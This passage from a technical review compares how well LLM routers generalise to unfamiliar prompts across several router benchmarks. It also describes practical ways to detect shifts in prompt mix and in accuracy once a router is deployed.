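With $\lambda=0$, utility is the average score, and no router that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on held-out families. The table compares scores on held-out and familiar families.

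| Method | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, held out | SPROUT, familiar | SPROUT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.22% | 79.21% | 84.34% | 84.45% |
| kNN, text | 79.25% | 79.00% | 86.65% | 80.35% |
| kNN, hidden state | 79.52% | 78.54% | 86.76% | 82.43% |
| Ridge regression, text | 79.41% | 79.21% | 86.65% | 83.28% |

On RouterBench, several routers scored exactly the same as the best single model, which would happen if they sent it every prompt. The oracle scored 91.9% on RouterBench and 97.7% on SPROUT, so other models correctly answered some prompts that the routers sent elsewhere. Because the oracle uses only one response per model and prompt, some of those answers were correct by chance.

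On SPROUT, text-based kNN beat the best single model by 2.3 points on familiar families and trailed it by 4.1 on held-out ones. If real requests were a mixture of the two, the router would do worse than the best single model once more than about 36% of requests were unfamiliar. With hidden states, the threshold would be about 55%.

The positive averages in the earlier table therefore depend on the values of $\lambda$. In more than half of the 13 settings, a correct answer is worth five cents or less. The results for $\lambda$ near zero are more relevant to a company that earns dollars from each correct answer. At those values, unfamiliar prompts are best sent to the strongest model.

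### Held-out datasets and domains in LLMRouterBench

*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different representation of prompts. A small decision model answers 16 questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires formal logic and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. Eight are yes-or-no questions and eight have four levels, which gives $8+8\times4=40$ probabilities. A set of decision trees then uses these probabilities to predict the score of each of 20 models.

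The table shows average accuracy over LLMRouterBench's 15 datasets. The familiar column averages five random splits. The domains in the last column are mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion in conversations.

| Input to the predictor | Familiar | Held-out dataset | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 probabilities | 72.08% | 67.02% | 65.66% |
| Text embedding | 71.16% | 67.29% | 67.31% |
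| Word weights | 70.87% | 66.68% | 65.62% |
| Domain label only | 71.08% | 65.94% | 65.64% |

Perifanis and colleagues don't compare the held-out results with those of a single model. But in another of their tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.23% on the same datasets, about two points more than any router here scored on unfamiliar datasets. This comparison slightly favours Qwen3-8B because they picked it using results from all 15 datasets.

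The last row is a baseline that sees only the domain label, so it must send every prompt in a held-out domain to the same model. The 40 probabilities did no better than this baseline, although they had the highest accuracy on familiar datasets. They can correctly describe an unfamiliar prompt as, for instance, exact, mathematical and long, but the predictor has no record of how the models perform on such prompts. A text embedding kept more of its accuracy, perhaps because it holds information that the 40 probabilities don't capture.

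### Does more varied training data help?

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, studied the simpler choice between GPT-5 and a small local model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their router predicts only whether the small model will succeed, using a probe on that model's hidden states. They trained it on 4,000 prompts each from Alpaca (general instructions), Big-Math and MMLU.

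The probe's average AUC was 0.687 on new prompts from those three sources and 0.655 on prompts from other sources. A small network using text embeddings fell from 0.595 to 0.552, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe, which uses hidden states, was therefore better on both kinds of prompt, and the two methods had similar drops of 0.032 and 0.043.

The drop looks small partly because each new source was closely related to one in the training data. Wu and colleagues also trained the probe on fewer sources and got the following AUCs on the new sources.

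| Test source | Trained on Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | Alpaca, Big-Math and MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (general instructions) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MATH | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The table supports the conclusion that adding a source of training data helps on similar tasks, which is narrower than the paper's claim that diverse data makes routers more robust. Adding mathematics prompts raised the AUC by 0.15 on MATH but by only 0.01 on MMLU-Pro, which stayed at the level of guessing until MMLU was added to the training set. Each figure comes from a single training run, but those differences are large.

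Builders who can't add labels can combine the existing ones more carefully. ProxRouter, which Shivam Patel, Neharika Jali and others proposed in 2025, weights the evidence about each model by how close it is to the new prompt and how uncertain it is. Torti and colleagues tested a version called KM-Prox, which groups the training prompts into 32 clusters. With text embeddings and settings chosen on validation families, KM-Prox beat the best single model on held-out RouterBench families, scoring 0.6764, but not on SPROUT, where it scored 0.7483. With hidden states, it scored 0.6984 and 0.7764, close to the other simple methods. Using hidden states to represent the prompt helped more reliably than combining more evidence.

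### Why kNN ranks low on RouterArena

kNN was second among the leading methods in the broadest comparison on familiar prompts, but it came 11th of 12 on the leaderboard that Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) published in *RouterArena*. Their 8,400 test prompts come from 23 datasets and cover 44 subject categories, from music to engineering. The highest score was 67.3, and kNN scored 55.8.

The low rank reflects kNN's training more than the method itself. Lu, Liu and colleagues trained kNN on RouterBench and then tested it on the new prompts. They didn't retrain the open-source routers on a common set of labels, and they gave each one the pool of models from its original paper. For kNN, that would mean RouterBench's 11 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The leaderboard also includes Microsoft's Azure router and GPT-5, which can use much newer models. A router that always picks the best of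 the older models may still rank below one that chooses less well among newer models.

The score also includes cost. With accuracy $A$ and a cost score $C$ that runs from 0 for the most expensive to 1 for the cheapest, it is

$$S=\frac{1.1\,AC}{0.1A+C}.$$

The cost score uses a logarithmic scale from $0.0044 to $200 per 1,000 prompts. A router with 60% accuracy scores 58.9 if it spends $1 per 1,000 prompts and 54.3 if it spends $10. Cost matters much less than accuracy, but a 4.6-point difference can move a router several ranks in the lower half of the table.

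The fairest comparison on the leaderboard is between kNN and a small neural network, since both learned from RouterBench. The network scored 57.8, two points more than kNN. In Torti and colleagues' held-out tests, text-based kNN also did slightly worse than a neural network. But when Li trained on one RouterBench dataset and tested on the others, kNN did about as well as the alternatives. kNN may do slightly worse on unfamiliar prompts, but its 11th place on RouterArena greatly exaggerates the difference.

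kNN did better on a separate test that reworded the prompts. It kept its original choice for 83% of prompts after paraphrases, typos and similar changes, compared with 54% for Azure's router and 35% for vLLM's. But a consistent router can still be wrong about a new task. RouteLLM never changed its choice and scored only 58.0.

### Subject or difficulty?

Routers would handle unfamiliar prompts better if they estimated difficulty instead of identifying the subject. A router that relies only on the subject might send "what is 15% of 80?" to the most expensive model because it looks like mathematics.

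Text embeddings contain little information about a prompt's difficulty. Torti and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of models that solved a prompt. Within a single subject of RouterBench, that share differed by an average of 0.246 between a prompt and its ten nearest neighbours, and by 0.257 between a prompt and random prompts from the same subject. The neighbours were only 4% closer in difficulty. In SPROUT they were 25% closer, but some of that may come from finer topics that the subject labels don't distinguish.

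Spending also gives a clue to whether a router recognises hard prompts. In RouterArena, GPT-5, Azure's router and two others spent considerably more on hard prompts than on easy ones, while some routers spent almost the same on both. Almost equal spending suggests that a router didn't recognise the difficulty, but higher spending doesn't prove that it did, because models also write longer answers to hard questions.

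### Noticing the shift in use

A builder can't hold out every task that users might bring, so a deployed router needs a way to detect that its prompts have changed. The easiest signal to collect is a prompt's distance to the training prompts, which needs no labels. The builder takes familiar prompts that the router didn't train on, measures each one's average distance to its nearest training prompts, and finds the value that 5% of them exceed. If 12% of the next 1,000 requests exceed that value, the mix of prompts has almost certainly changed, because chance would rarely push the share above 6.5%.

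Distance can still miss a harmful shift, because a new prompt may lie close to a family with the wrong format, as MT-Bench prompts did. The builder can estimate how often this happens by holding out each family and counting how many of its prompts the threshold fails to flag. It also helps to track the share of free-form requests and which training families supply the neighbours.

Another option is a classifier that detects requests outside the supported subjects. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a system that handles law, finance and healthcare, using seven other datasets of prompts that might fall outside those subjects. A small network that uses the words in a prompt but not their order reached 88% accuracy in under 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every request. However, it only detects unfamiliar subjects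 and can't tell whether a model is a bad choice for the prompt.

A router's own confidence does not reliably show when it has chosen the wrong model. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) warns that confidence scores often become unreliable when the prompts change. Perifanis and colleagues instead measured how uncertain the decision model was in answering their 16 questions about a prompt. On familiar datasets, this identified routing errors slightly better than the margin between the top models' estimates did. They then set a threshold on familiar prompts and used it to reject the most uncertain prompts from held-out domains. This removed about 3% of the prompts and raised accuracy only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The decision model could be certain of its description of a prompt even when the router had no information about how the candidate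 models would handle it.

The second signal is growth in the gap between the router's estimated success rates and the actual ones. Measuring it requires scores for at least some responses, which can come from unit tests, a judge model or people who check a random sample. The highest estimate is usually too high even on familiar prompts, so some gap is expected. Suppose the estimates for the chosen models average 75%, and 69% of 500 scored responses are correct. The standard error is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the estimates were already six points too high in testing, the gap hasn't grown. The builder should track the gap separately for each kind of request with enough scored responses.

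The success rate may also fall because a provider has changed a model or the scorer has broken. The builder can check for this by rerunning the same few hundred old prompts every month. If success falls on those too, the users' prompts aren't the cause.

Neither signal shows whether another model would have done better. To find out, the builder has to send a small random sample of requests to other models as well. For example, a service with 10,000 requests a day could sample 1% of them to compare the router with the best single model. If the router chose that model for 60 of the 100 sampled requests, only the other 40 would need an extra call. Over 20 days, the service would collect 2,000 comparisons with 800 extra calls, which would cost about $14 at the 1.7 cents per response that Li and colleagues paid for flagship models. If exactly one of the two, the router's choice or the single model,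 is right on 15% of the sampled requests, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.9 percentage points. Scoring the responses will probably cost more than generating them.

The sample has to be random, because checking only requests that look unusual would miss unfamiliar ones that look ordinary. The builder can add a separate sample of flagged requests to find out what they are.

If the router loses to the best single model on some kind of request, the builder can immediately send that kind to the best single model. Running the whole pool on the sampled requests then provides labels for retraining. With ten models, sampling 100 requests a day requires 900 extra calls, which cost about $15. That produces 3,000 labelled prompts in a month. This is fewer than the 4,000 MMLU prompts that raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' probe above guessing on MMLU-Pro, but they come from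 current user requests.
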